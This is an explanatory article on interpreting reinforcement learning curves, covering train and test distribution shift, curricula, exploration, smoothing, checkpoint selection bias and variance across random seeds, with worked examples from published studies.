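# Reading reinforcement learning curves when training and test conditions differ

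## What is a learning curve in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A learning curve is a graph of the agent's progress, with the amount of training on the horizontal axis and the average reward on the vertical axis. Researchers use these curves to judge whether training works, compare methods and decide when to stop. But a curve shows only how the agent performs in the situations where it was measured, and people may later use it in quite different ones.

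### A mouse in a maze

In one reinforcement learning game, a simulated mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) presents Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games that includes this one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on variants of it.

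The mouse is the agent and the maze is its *environment*. At each step the mouse observes the maze and moves up, down, left or right. The environment then supplies a *reward*, which is a number, here 1 if the mouse has just reached the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mouse's *policy* gives the probability of each possible move in every situation. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, so that moves that tend to lead to reward become more likely. An *episode* is one attempt at a maze, which ends when the mouse finds the cheese or time runs out.

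The *return* is the total reward of one episode. Many experimenters discount later rewards so that speed counts as well as success. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze task in which every step of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps earns a return of about 0.86 and one that needs 200 steps earns about 0.13, whereas both would earn 1 without the discount.

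A *level* is one specific configuration of the environment, for example a particular layout of walls, starting square and position of the cheese. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "context" and require that it stay fixed within an episode. The idea also applies outside games. For a program that plans medical treatment, each patient is in effect a level. For a self-driving car, the level includes the city, the weather and the time of day. A *distribution* over levels gives the probability of each one.

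A *run* is one complete training of an agent from scratch. Patterson and colleagues compare a learning algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat, and each agent it produces to an individual rat. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same mazes can produce different policies, because the network's initial weights and the agent's experience both depend on chance. Experimenters usually identify a run by its *random seed*, the number used to start the random number generator. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved at one moment of a run. An *evaluation* measures a checkpoint's policy by letting it play episodes with learning switched off. Because the policy no longer changes, the experimenter can run as many episodes as the measurement needs.

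### The quantity behind the curve

Some mazes are harder than others, so a single number for "how well the mouse does" needs two rounds of averaging. Write $V(p; \ell)$ for the expected return of policy $p$ in level $\ell$, that is, the average over all the chance events that could occur in that one maze. The average return of $p$ on a distribution $D$ is then

$$J(p; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim D}\,[\,V(p; \ell)\,],$$

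the mean of these expected returns over levels that come up with the probabilities in $D$. Kirk and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both define this quantity, in their own symbols.

Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in 95% of its episodes in small mazes and 55% in large ones, with no discount. If nine mazes in ten are small, $J$ is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91. If half are small, $J$ is 0.75, even though the policy is the same. An agent's average return therefore depends on the distribution of levels, and a curve is hard to interpret if its caption doesn't state that distribution.

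Experimenters can calculate $J$ exactly only in very small problems. Otherwise they estimate it by letting the agent play $N$ episodes in levels sampled from $D$ and averaging the returns. Each point on a learning curve is such an estimate, and its chance error shrinks as $N$ grows. The choice of $N$ varies a good deal between studies. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) averaged 10,000 episodes for each data point in their main experiments on CoinRun, a game whose only reward comes from collecting a coin at the end of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their mice on batches of 256 mazes. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 independent episodes and about 1.9 points with 256.

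Another way to draw a learning curve is to average the results of the agent's latest training episodes, which takes no extra computing. However, the policy was changing during those episodes, so each point mixes the results of several slightly different policies. It also includes the effects of any random moves the agent made to explore. Evaluating a checkpoint avoids both problems but takes more computing.

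### Axes and shaded bands

The horizontal axis may count episodes, network updates or environment steps, and the choice can change how quickly an agent seems to learn. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and plays almost perfectly in its second, and another that stumbles on the goal after 100 steps. The first agent seems to learn much faster when performance is plotted by episode, but the two might look about the same when it is plotted by step. For this reason they prefer steps, at least when the experimenter cares how much experience the agent needs.

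Their own curve for a single agent in a maze shows what raw data look like. It starts just below 0.2 because the agent found the goal by chance in fewer than 200 steps. It then stays at zero throughout a very long second episode. Towards the end, when the agent reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, it hovers between about 0.84 and 0.86. Most published curves are much smoother because they plot the mean of several runs, and it is possible that no individual agent behaved like the mean.

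Some graphs with return on the vertical axis are not learning curves. Cobbe and colleagues also plot the final return of their CoinRun agents against the number of levels in the training set, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot final return against the share of unusual mazes in training. Each point in these graphs summarises agents that have finished training, so a rise from left to right is not evidence that any one agent improved over time.

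The shaded band around a curve usually expresses differences between runs, but it has no fixed meaning:

- In the CoinRun graphs of Cobbe and colleagues it is the standard deviation across runs, a measure of how far single runs lie from the mean.
- Abdel Sadek and colleagues shade one standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With nine runs, this makes the band a third as wide for exactly the same data.
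- A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the mean, and it narrows towards nothing as runs accumulate.
- A tolerance interval, which Patterson and colleagues recommend for showing variation, is a range meant to contain a chosen share of all the agents that the algorithm would produce, say 90%. More runs make it more accurate, but it does not shrink to zero.

A thin band may mean that all the agents behave alike, or only that the experimenter ran many of them. The band also doesn't show differences between levels, because the calculation uses only one average per run.

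### Why there was no customary test set

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, researchers set aside part of the data before training and test the finished model on it. Reinforcement learning developed without this practice, which was reasonable for its original problems because the agent typically had to control one given system and would perform in the same environment in which it had learned. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, notes that in small problems we can assume all the states are known in advance. A table can then hold a value for each state, and the agent has little need to generalise.

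Researchers kept this custom after those conditions no longer held. Kirk and colleagues observe that on two widely used benchmarks, Atari video games and the simulated bodies of MuJoCo, researchers evaluate a policy on exactly the environment in which it trained. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes evaluation by training return as standard practice for continuous control, where the actions are quantities such as the force of a motor. Supervised learning has techniques, known as regularisation, that make a model less likely to memorise its examples. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom used them in deep reinforcement learning because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. Kirk and colleagues report that policies trained in this way did badly on even slightly altered environments.

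A deeper difference from supervised learning is that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. If our mouse finds cheese near the top-left corner a few times early on and starts to head there first, most of its later experience comes from corridors on the way to that corner, and it learns little about the rest of the maze. The mouse's mazes are drawn from the distribution $D$, but which parts of them it sees depends on its policy, which keeps changing. Since there is no fixed dataset to split, an experimenter who wants a test set has to split the levels instead.

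Some training methods also let the agent's results influence the choice of levels. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, one family of methods favours mazes in which the agent appears to fall furthest short of the best possible return. The average return during such training is measured on a mix of levels that changes with the agent, and it may be low because the method keeps selecting levels that the agent handles poorly.

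### The generalisation gap

Once there are two sets of levels, there are two curves. The *training curve* plots average return on the training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, and the *test curve* plots average return in evaluations on the test distribution $D_{\text{test}}$, the one on which performance is to be known. The *generalisation gap* of a policy is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap}(p) = J(p; D_{\text{train}}) - J(p; D_{\text{test}}).$$

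Both Kirk and colleagues and Lyle define it in this order, so a positive gap means that the agent does worse in the test. (In supervised learning the order is the reverse, because there one measures error, and more of it is worse.)

The gap is easy to misuse. A mouse that moves at random will probably have a gap near zero because it does equally badly in both sets of mazes. If the test mazes are easier than the training mazes, the gap can be zero or negative even for an agent that has memorised a good deal. And if rewards are on different scales in the two sets, the size of the gap means little.

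Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap between training and test returns. Suppose agent A earns 0.95 in training and 0.70 in the test, while agent B earns 0.68 and 0.65. A is better on the test levels, but B's training return predicts its test return much better, so somebody who needs assurance in a new setting might prefer B. That argument assumes that B's gap would stay small in the new setting, which we can't establish from these returns. Kirk and colleagues recommend putting test performance first and reporting the gap beside it, which seems right.

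### Three ways in which conditions can differ

A gap can have quite different causes, depending on how the test distribution departs from the training distribution.

**New levels from the same distribution.** An agent might train on 500 mazes from a generator and be tested on other mazes from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues set up CoinRun this way, training agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and testing them on levels they had never seen. Even here, $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{test}}$ are not strictly identical, because training draws each of the 500 mazes with probability 1/500 and never draws any others. But the two sets of mazes don't differ systematically, so a drop in return suggests that the agent has learned peculiarities of its training mazes. Measuring the drop requires only new levels from the generator.

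**The same kinds of level at different frequencies.** Here the agent meets every kind of level during training, though some kinds only rarely, and the rare kinds become common afterwards. In one experiment of Abdel Sadek and colleagues the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner of the maze. They vary the share of training mazes from a second generator, which places the cheese elsewhere, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and then evaluate the mouse only on mazes of that second sort. If $\alpha$ is this share, the average return in training is

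$$J(p; D_{\text{train}}) = (1-\alpha)\,J(p; D_{\text{corner}}) + \alpha\,J(p; D_{\text{elsewhere}}).$$

Changing $\alpha$ alone changes $J$, even when the policy stays the same and every kind of maze is familiar. In the example of the mouse with small and large mazes, the average return fell from 0.91 to 0.75 only because large mazes became more frequent. An experimenter who has measured the return on each kind of maze separately can calculate the new average from the new weights, but the overall training curve does not contain those separate figures.

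If the mouse trains in mazes of up to 15 squares a side and then has to search mazes of 25, reweighting earlier results can't show how well it will do, because no earlier episode took place in a maze of that size. Kirk and colleagues call this extrapolation, and use interpolation for cases where test values lie between those that occurred in training. They also describe an intermediate case, in which each value occurred in training but the combination did not, such as a large maze with scarce cheese. The best-known practical example of testing outside the training range comes from robotics, where a policy learns in simulation and then has to control a physical machine. Engineers often randomise the simulator's settings widely in the hope that reality will fall within the range, or close to it, but they can find out whether it did only by measuring the policy's performance on the machine.

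The boundaries between these kinds of difference are not always sharp. When $\alpha$ is zero in the cheese experiment, the mouse never sees cheese away from the corner during training, so the difference is no longer one of frequency, and cheese elsewhere is outside the training range. A real change of conditions is also likely to combine all three kinds. A car with a driving policy trained in a few dry cities will encounter new streets of a familiar type when it moves elsewhere, along with more rain and perhaps its first snow.

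## When does a change in the curve mean a change in the agent?

Conditions can also change while the agent is still learning. Suppose a training program always gives the mouse mazes that it solves about half the time, moving on to larger ones as the mouse improves. Researchers call such a schedule a *curriculum*. Early in training, the mouse solves 50% of small mazes and 5% of large ones, so the program gives it small ones. Later, it solves 98% of small mazes and 50% of large ones, so the program gives it large ones. The training curve is at 0.50 both times, even though the success rate on a fixed test set of half small and half large mazes rises from 0.275 to 0.74.

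Write $p_0$ and $D_0$ for the earlier policy and levels, and $p_1$ and $D_1$ for the later ones. The change in average return then splits into two parts:

$$J(p_1; D_1) - J(p_0; D_0) = [\,J(p_1; D_1) - J(p_0; D_1)\,] + [\,J(p_0; D_1) - J(p_0; D_0)\,].$$

The first bracket compares two policies on the same levels, so it measures a change in the agent. The second compares one policy on two sets of levels, so it measures a change in the conditions. For the mouse they come to +0.45 and −0.45, which is why the curve is flat. The training log does not contain $J(p_0; D_1)$, but an experimenter who has kept the old checkpoint can measure it by running that checkpoint on the new levels. (If we hold the earlier levels fixed instead, the two parts are +0.48 and −0.48, so the exact split depends on that choice.)

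The same reasoning applies to anything else that affects the return but isn't part of the policy, such as the time limit, the amount of random exploration or the opponent. For example, a program that learns chess by playing against its current self wins about half of its decisive games no matter how strong it becomes.

### Rises and jumps

A steady rise usually means that the agent is learning, but the return logged during training also rises when the experimenter phases out exploration. Many agents take a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, for example, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) lower ε from 1.0 to 0.01 during training.

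Suppose a robot has to take 50 steps along a ledge, and any random action makes it fall. If it acts randomly with probability ε at each step, an otherwise flawless policy succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{50}$. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 during training raises the success rate on the training curve from 0.5% to 61%, even if the policy hasn't changed. An evaluation without random actions would give 100% throughout.

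Other agents have no such schedule, because the policy itself assigns a probability to every action. For these agents, it helps to also measure the policy's *entropy*, $-\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$, averaged over the situations the agent meets. With four possible moves, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ when all are equally likely and zero when the agent always makes the same one. If the return rises while the entropy falls, the agent may have found better moves, or it may only have become more consistent in making the moves it already favoured. To find out, the experimenter can make an earlier checkpoint always play its most probable move. If that checkpoint then does as well as the later one, the agent has mostly become more consistent.

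A smooth rise may also be an average of sudden ones. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 at different times, their mean climbs in ten steps of 0.1, and only the individual curves show the jumps.

When the curve of a single run jumps, the agent may have discovered something, such as a route to a reward it had never reached. The jump may also coincide with a new stage of the curriculum, a different reward scale or a restart with altered settings. It makes sense to check the log for such changes first, because this takes little effort. The experimenter can then evaluate the checkpoints from just before and just after the jump on the same levels.

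It also helps to count what the agent does. In one task from Corazza and colleagues, the agent treats a patient whose symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited certain gene sites in a particular order, and tend to improve after that. In another, the agent controls traffic lights, and a certain pattern of signals permanently increases congestion. The agent can't directly observe either change, but the experimenters recorded how often each one happened, along with the return.

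The paper's own method, TCIRL, infers the hidden rule from events in its episodes. In the traffic task, all 50 TCIRL runs first learned a policy that caused the congestion in most episodes. All 50 later learned to avoid it, and from step 165,000 on none caused it in most episodes, a reversal that could not be detected from the return alone.

### Plateaus

A flat curve can mean that the agent has nothing left to learn, that it has stopped learning too early, or that it is still improving in a way the return doesn't measure. The last case is easy to check in the maze. Without discounting, a mouse that always finds the cheese earns a return of 1 per episode, so the curve can't rise any further even if the mouse is getting faster. A plot of episode length would show this improvement, for example as a fall from 200 steps to 15.

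If the return is low and flat, entropy can hint at the cause. A value near zero suggests that the agent has settled on a poor habit and stopped trying alternatives. If entropy has stayed close to its maximum, the agent is still acting almost at random, perhaps because it rarely reaches a reward and so has little to learn from. Neither reading is conclusive, since a good policy may also have low entropy.

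The most informative comparison is with the best possible return, but this is rarely known. Corazza and colleagues could calculate it for the traffic task because they knew all the transition probabilities. The optimal policy earns an average of 68.3 points per episode, while TCIRL ended at 64.2. TCIRL's curve was still rising slowly, by 1.3 points over the last 100,000 of 500,000 steps.

In the medical task, the agent seemed to have stopped improving, as its score changed by less than 0.1 points over the last 100,000 steps and ended at 83.6. This was not the limit of the task, because a variant of the same method that used each observed transition to update several value estimates at once reached 86.2. By the tenth step, the variant had triggered the recovery in 92% of its final evaluation episodes and the original in 52%, which accounts for at least part of the difference in score. The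 original may have levelled off because the learning rate in these agents shrinks with every update.

Another possible cause is that the agent lacks the information it needs. In the same traffic task, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, ended with a return of only 46.1. It could see only the last four observations, which may have been too few. To test this, Corazza and colleagues searched for fixed cycles of actions that a controller with the same four-observation window could carry out. The best cycle earned 63.2, so four observations are enough for a much better policy, and the DQN's low return must come from how it learned.

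### Collapses and oscillations

Reinforcement learning is prone to real collapses because the agent produces its own training data. A bad update makes the policy worse, the worse policy gathers less useful experience, and the next update uses that experience. Many algorithms also *bootstrap*, meaning they adjust one value estimate towards another, so errors can spread between estimates. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) review these causes in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that the usual remedies reduce the instability without removing it. One remedy, used in the popular algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is to limit how far the policy may move in a single update.

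When the curve falls, an experimenter can run a checkpoint from before the fall under the current conditions. If the checkpoint still does well, the policy has deteriorated. If it also does badly, something else has changed, such as the mix of levels. The experimenter can also check the *KL divergence* between successive policies, which measures how much an update changed the action probabilities. A spike just before the fall suggests that an update was too large.

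Episode length helps identify the kind of failure. In a walking task, short episodes usually mean the robot falls over, while in a maze, long ones mean the mouse gets lost. Training logs often already contain such measurements. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public archive of nearly 25,000 training runs, with logs that include episode length, exploration rate and, for PPO, entropy and approximate KL divergence.

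When a curve oscillates, the main alternative to a real change in the agent is chance error in the evaluation. To check for this, the experimenter can evaluate one checkpoint several times with fresh episodes. If its results vary as much as those of successive checkpoints, the oscillation is not evidence that the policy is changing.

Corazza and colleagues offer a good measure of how large real oscillations can be. They paused training every 1,000 steps and evaluated the agent on the same 50 episode seeds with exploration switched off, which gave 501 checkpoints in each of 50 runs. An episode can earn at most 100 points, and for each run they calculated the standard deviation of the return over the last 20 checkpoints. For the DQN agents, the median over the runs was large, between 5.1 and 21.0 points depending on the task and on how many observations the agent could see. For TCIRL it was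 at most 0.6.

Chance can't explain the most extreme cases. In the medical task, 39 of the 50 runs of the four-observation DQN went from triggering the recovery in at least 90% of evaluation episodes to 20% or less, at least once within those last 20 checkpoints. If the policy had a constant rate of 55%, the standard error with 50 episodes would be about 7 percentage points, so both readings would be about five standard errors off. These agents really were changing, and stopping training a few thousand steps earlier or later might have produced a very different one.

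### Logged returns and separate evaluations

Huang and colleagues looked at how a selection of influential papers draw their learning curves. Some papers plot the return logged during training. Others plot the results of separate evaluations, which Huang and colleagues consider common and more precise. A few older papers do not say which they plot. The selection was not systematic, so we can't infer from it how common each practice is, but it does show that two curves labelled "return" may not measure the same thing.

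Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO agents on seven simulated control tasks, from landing a spacecraft to walking on two legs, with 30 runs per task. They used each policy's average return over 500 separate episodes as its reference value. They compared this with two estimates that took less computation, one from the last 50 completed training episodes and one from only five separate evaluation episodes. The evaluation curve followed the reference closely, including its drops. The training curve was generally smoother and often rose too steadily. When it did show a drop, the drop was usually too small or too late.

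Exploration, the mixing of successive policies, and differences in starting states all add to the error of the training estimate. Because of the mixing, using more training episodes doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. In two of the seven tasks it made the estimate less accurate, because the extra episodes came from policies that were less and less like the current one.

If the agent will keep exploring in use, the logged return, which includes exploration, may be more relevant than the return without it. Switching exploration off also does not always raise the score. A mouse that always makes its most probable move can get stuck going back and forth between two squares, where an occasional random move would free it.

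Randomness can also come from the environment, and experimenters have added it to the Atari benchmark. The benchmark's emulator is deterministic, so the same sequence of joystick moves from the start of a game always produces the same score, and an agent could do well by memorising a sequence. Experimenters at first countered this with *random starts*, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it takes control.

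*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) recommended *sticky actions* instead. At every step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action rather than taking the new one, so the disturbance continues throughout the game. The same policy can score quite differently with sticky actions than without them, so a gap between an older Atari curve and a newer one may not reflect a difference between algorithms.

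### Smoothing and delay

Raw curves are jagged, and many authors smooth them. A common method is the exponential moving average, in which each plotted value $s_t$ combines the previous plotted value with the new measurement $x_t$:

$$s_t = \beta\, s_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, x_t.$$

Corazza and colleagues use a time constant of 10,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, this makes $\beta$ about 0.905. If the agent suddenly and permanently improves, the smoothed curve covers about 63% of the jump after 10,000 steps and 95% after 30,000. If the agent fails completely at one checkpoint and recovers by the next, a smoothed curve at 1.0 dips only to about 0.9.

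A plain moving average over the last $k$ points turns a jump into a ramp $k$ points long. Centring the window on each point avoids most of the delay, but then the curve starts to rise before the agent has improved. When the window covers a fixed number of episodes, the delay in environment steps depends on how long the episodes are. If episodes shorten from 200 steps to 15 as the agent learns, a hundred-episode window shrinks from 20,000 steps to 1,500, and changes late in training look sharper than equally sudden changes early on.

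Echevarrieta and colleagues point out that smoothing can make a run appear to improve until the end even though its best policy came earlier. Smoothing also turns the final value into an average over recent checkpoints, which Corazza and colleagues use to score each run. For a DQN that swings between success and failure, this average may not resemble the return of any policy the run produced. It is still a reasonable summary of the end of training, and their main comparisons come out the same when they score only the final checkpoint.

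Readers often can't tell what smoothing an author has applied. Among the papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed, the original PPO paper probably smooths its curves without mentioning it. The Rainbow and TD3 papers mention smoothing but don't explain the method, and only one paper describes its smoothing precisely. The review lists two papers under both raw and smoothed curves, which may be a slip but also suggests how hard it is to tell whether a curve has been smoothed.

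Huang and colleagues found the same lack of uniformity in the shaded bands, which several papers leave unexplained or omit altogether.

### The last checkpoint or the best one

A run produces many policies, and the experimenter has to decide which one to report. Picking the highest point on the curve partly selects for luck.

Suppose learning has come to a halt, and 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.50. The experimenter plays 100 episodes with each, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The expected maximum is therefore

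$$0.50 + 1.87 \times 0.05 \approx 0.59.$$

There is a 37% chance that at least one checkpoint will measure above 0.60. If the experimenter picks the best of 100 checkpoints, for instance 20 from each of five runs, the expected maximum rises to about 0.625. Using more episodes per checkpoint shrinks the bias. With 10,000 episodes each, the best of 20 would measure about 0.509 on average. It takes less computation to play fresh episodes with the chosen checkpoint and report only their average, which will be close to 0.50.

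If the checkpoints really differ, the highest score partly reflects a better agent and partly luck. Whether or not they differ, it is not comparable with a score from the end of training. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* what can happen when papers mix the two kinds of score. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits the agent to 100,000 steps per game, about two to three hours of play. They trained 100 agents per game for each of five algorithms and scored each agent on 100 episodes after training.

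Two of the algorithms were DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to learn from little experience, and CURL, which adds a separate learning task to help the network interpret images. CURL had the better published score, but that score came from a protocol that took a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER under CURL's protocol, it scored far above CURL's published result. Their own runs of both algorithms, scored the same way, also strongly favour DER. So the published ranking was probably wrong, and the change of protocol had a larger effect than the actual difference between the algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues also attribute much of the reported advantage of a third algorithm, SUNRISE, over DER to the same kind of mismatch.

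Agarwal and colleagues describe averaging returns over the final training episodes as a typical and relatively safe way to score an algorithm. Although training returns are poor estimates, final training returns allow a fair comparison of how algorithms behave at the end of training if every paper applies the same rule. They are less suitable for choosing one policy from a run to use.

For that purpose, Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three rules: keep the last policy, keep the one with the best recent training episodes, or keep the one that does best in separate evaluations. They limited the evaluations to about 20% of the cost of training. To relate the results to the shape of the curve, they defined the *degradation* of a run at time $t$ as

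$$\delta_t = \frac{f^*_t - f_t}{f^*_t - \min(f_t, m_t)},$$

where $f_t$ is the return of the current policy, $f^*_t$ the best return so far and $m_t$ the mean return so far. It is 0 when the current policy is the best yet, and 1 when performance has dropped to the run's own average or below. If the best return is 0.9, the mean 0.5 and the current return 0.7, degradation is 0.5. Its median ranged from 0.02 in the spacecraft task to 0.44 in one of the walking tasks.

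The table gives the share of comparisons in which one rule picked a better policy than another, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Separate evaluation beats training episodes | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training episodes beat last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Part of the trend in the top row follows from the definition of high degradation, which is that the last policy is much worse than an earlier one, so almost any sensible search will find a better one. The middle row is better evidence for separate evaluations, because the rule based on training episodes could also select an earlier policy but often failed to find a good one.

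These percentages measure how often one rule does better than another, but not by how much. Echevarrieta and colleagues also calculated where each chosen policy's return fell between the worst and best returns of the run. They did this for every task in three phases of training, which gave 21 combinations. The median for the last policy was more than 75% of the way from worst to best in 20 combinations, and the median for policies chosen by separate evaluations passed that level in all 21. So keeping the last policy is often good enough, but it is riskiest early in training or when the run is unstable.

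Separate evaluations with only five episodes worked well, even though luck can easily decide a maximum, because the policies in these tasks differed by much more than the chance error. The ranking of policies from five episodes had an average correlation of between 0.84 and 0.98 with the ranking from 500, depending on the task. Echevarrieta and colleagues also used the same starting states for every policy in a run, so no policy did better merely because it drew easier ones. They scored the chosen policy on the 500 reference episodes, which had different starting states, so a lucky result in the selection could not inflate the final score.

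Each of the seven tasks uses the same conditions for training and evaluation, and the only algorithm is PPO. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the best checkpoint under the training conditions would also be the best on a different test distribution.

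## How much of a curve depends on the random seed?

Comparing checkpoints shows how an agent changes within one run. If the experimenter trains again and changes only the random seed, the whole curve can differ, and the new agent may fail at a task that the old one mastered.

### Where the differences come from

The network's initial weights and the agent's experience both vary by chance between runs, and Patterson and colleagues compare them to nature and nurture. Experience varies because each agent explores at random and because the environment may add chance events, such as a random starting square, a random choice of maze or Atari's sticky actions.

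Small early differences between runs can grow because each agent learns from the data it produces. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents in Atari games, notes that unlucky initial weights or a few unlucky early actions can lead an agent to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Such a run may never achieve a high return, however long training continues.

Hardware can also change the result, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, and training can amplify the tiny discrepancy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two runs with the same seed may therefore still differ. They also argue that having everyone use the same seeds would not solve the problem, because those seeds might suit some algorithms better than others, and we would still not know how an algorithm performs with other seeds.

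### How large the differences are

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents with identical settings for each combination of algorithm and task. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes, so an agent that learned late scored lower than one that learned early. To measure the differences between runs, they took the scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles, $Q_5$ and $Q_{95}$, and calculated

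$$\text{spread} = \frac{Q_{95} - Q_5}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}},$$

where the denominator is the range of scores that the task allows, or the observed range where the limits are unknown. A spread of 30% means that the middle 90% of the runs extend over 30% of the scale.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Average spread, whole run | Average spread, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 robot tasks | 29% | 33% |
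| SAC | 21 robot tasks | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 21 robot tasks | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 robot tasks | 18% | 17% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 17% | 24% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 14% | 21% |

SAC learns from a store of past experience, and the two versions of TD-MPC plan with a learned model of the environment. The last column covers the final 100,000 steps of the robot tasks and the final 500,000 steps of the Atari games. For four of the six algorithms, the spread is larger at the end, whereas it would be much smaller if the runs differed only in how soon they learned.

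In the supervised learning experiments, which included classifying handwritten digits and small photographs, the spread was at most 5%. This figure can't be used to calculate exactly how much more variable reinforcement learning is, because accuracy and return are on different scales and digit recognition is so easy that almost any run comes close to the maximum. But none of the supervised runs collapsed, whereas many runs did in some of the robot tasks.

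The 21 robot tasks are also a favourable selection from a set of 48. Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task where at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run stayed below 200 out of 1,000, because runs that all fail have similar scores and would make the algorithm look consistent.

The spread between runs depends on the algorithm's design as well as on luck. When Tanaka and Mahmood added two kinds of normalisation, which keep the signals inside the network on a steady scale, PPO's runs generally moved closer together. The same change had little effect on SAC's spread, and in some tasks increased it.

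### One algorithm that looked like two

Researchers knew about this problem well before these measurements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. All ten used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, with the same settings but different seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's mean. A statistical test of the difference between the two curves gave p = 0.0016, which most readers would take as strong evidence that the curves came from different algorithms.

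Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking division shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported similar results for random groups of runs with TRPO and with DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions. It also mentions published code that searches for the best seed.

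Henderson and colleagues found that some papers averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best of a larger number. Reporting only the best runs inflates the score through luck, as picking the best checkpoint does. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the algorithm's true mean. In one set of five DDPG runs on the cheetah task, the standard deviation was 1,341 points, so reporting the best five of ten would add about 990 points to a mean of roughly 3,500.

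That standard deviation comes from Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They begin with a comparison of "Algo1" and "Algo2" on the cheetah task, with five runs each, and apply Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N + s_2^2/N}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's mean score, $s$ its standard deviation and $N$ the number of runs per group. The test gave p = 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but both names in fact stand for the same implementation of DDPG.

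At that threshold, a correct test should give such a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical algorithms. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave false alarms slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, did so about 10% of the time. So the division by Henderson and colleagues was unusual, but a researcher who makes dozens of comparisons should expect a few like it.

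### How many runs a comparison needs

Small samples also hide real differences. In another experiment, Colas and colleagues compared two ways for DDPG to explore, adding noise to the actions and adding noise to the network's weights. With five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs per group and 19% with ten. When they used ten, the test gave p = 0.0037.

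A rough formula shows how the requirement grows. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two algorithms whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each algorithm needs about

$$N \approx 12.4\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. The numbers above give about 9, close to the ten that Colas and colleagues calculated with the exact method. To detect half the difference, the experimenter would need about four times as many runs.

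$\sigma$ is unknown, and a small pilot study estimates it poorly. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the correct number of runs is 17, but a pilot of five could plausibly underestimate $\sigma$ by 40%, making 7 runs appear sufficient. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs than the calculation prescribes. This is sound advice, but a researcher who can do 20 pilot runs per algorithm may already have enough data for the comparison.

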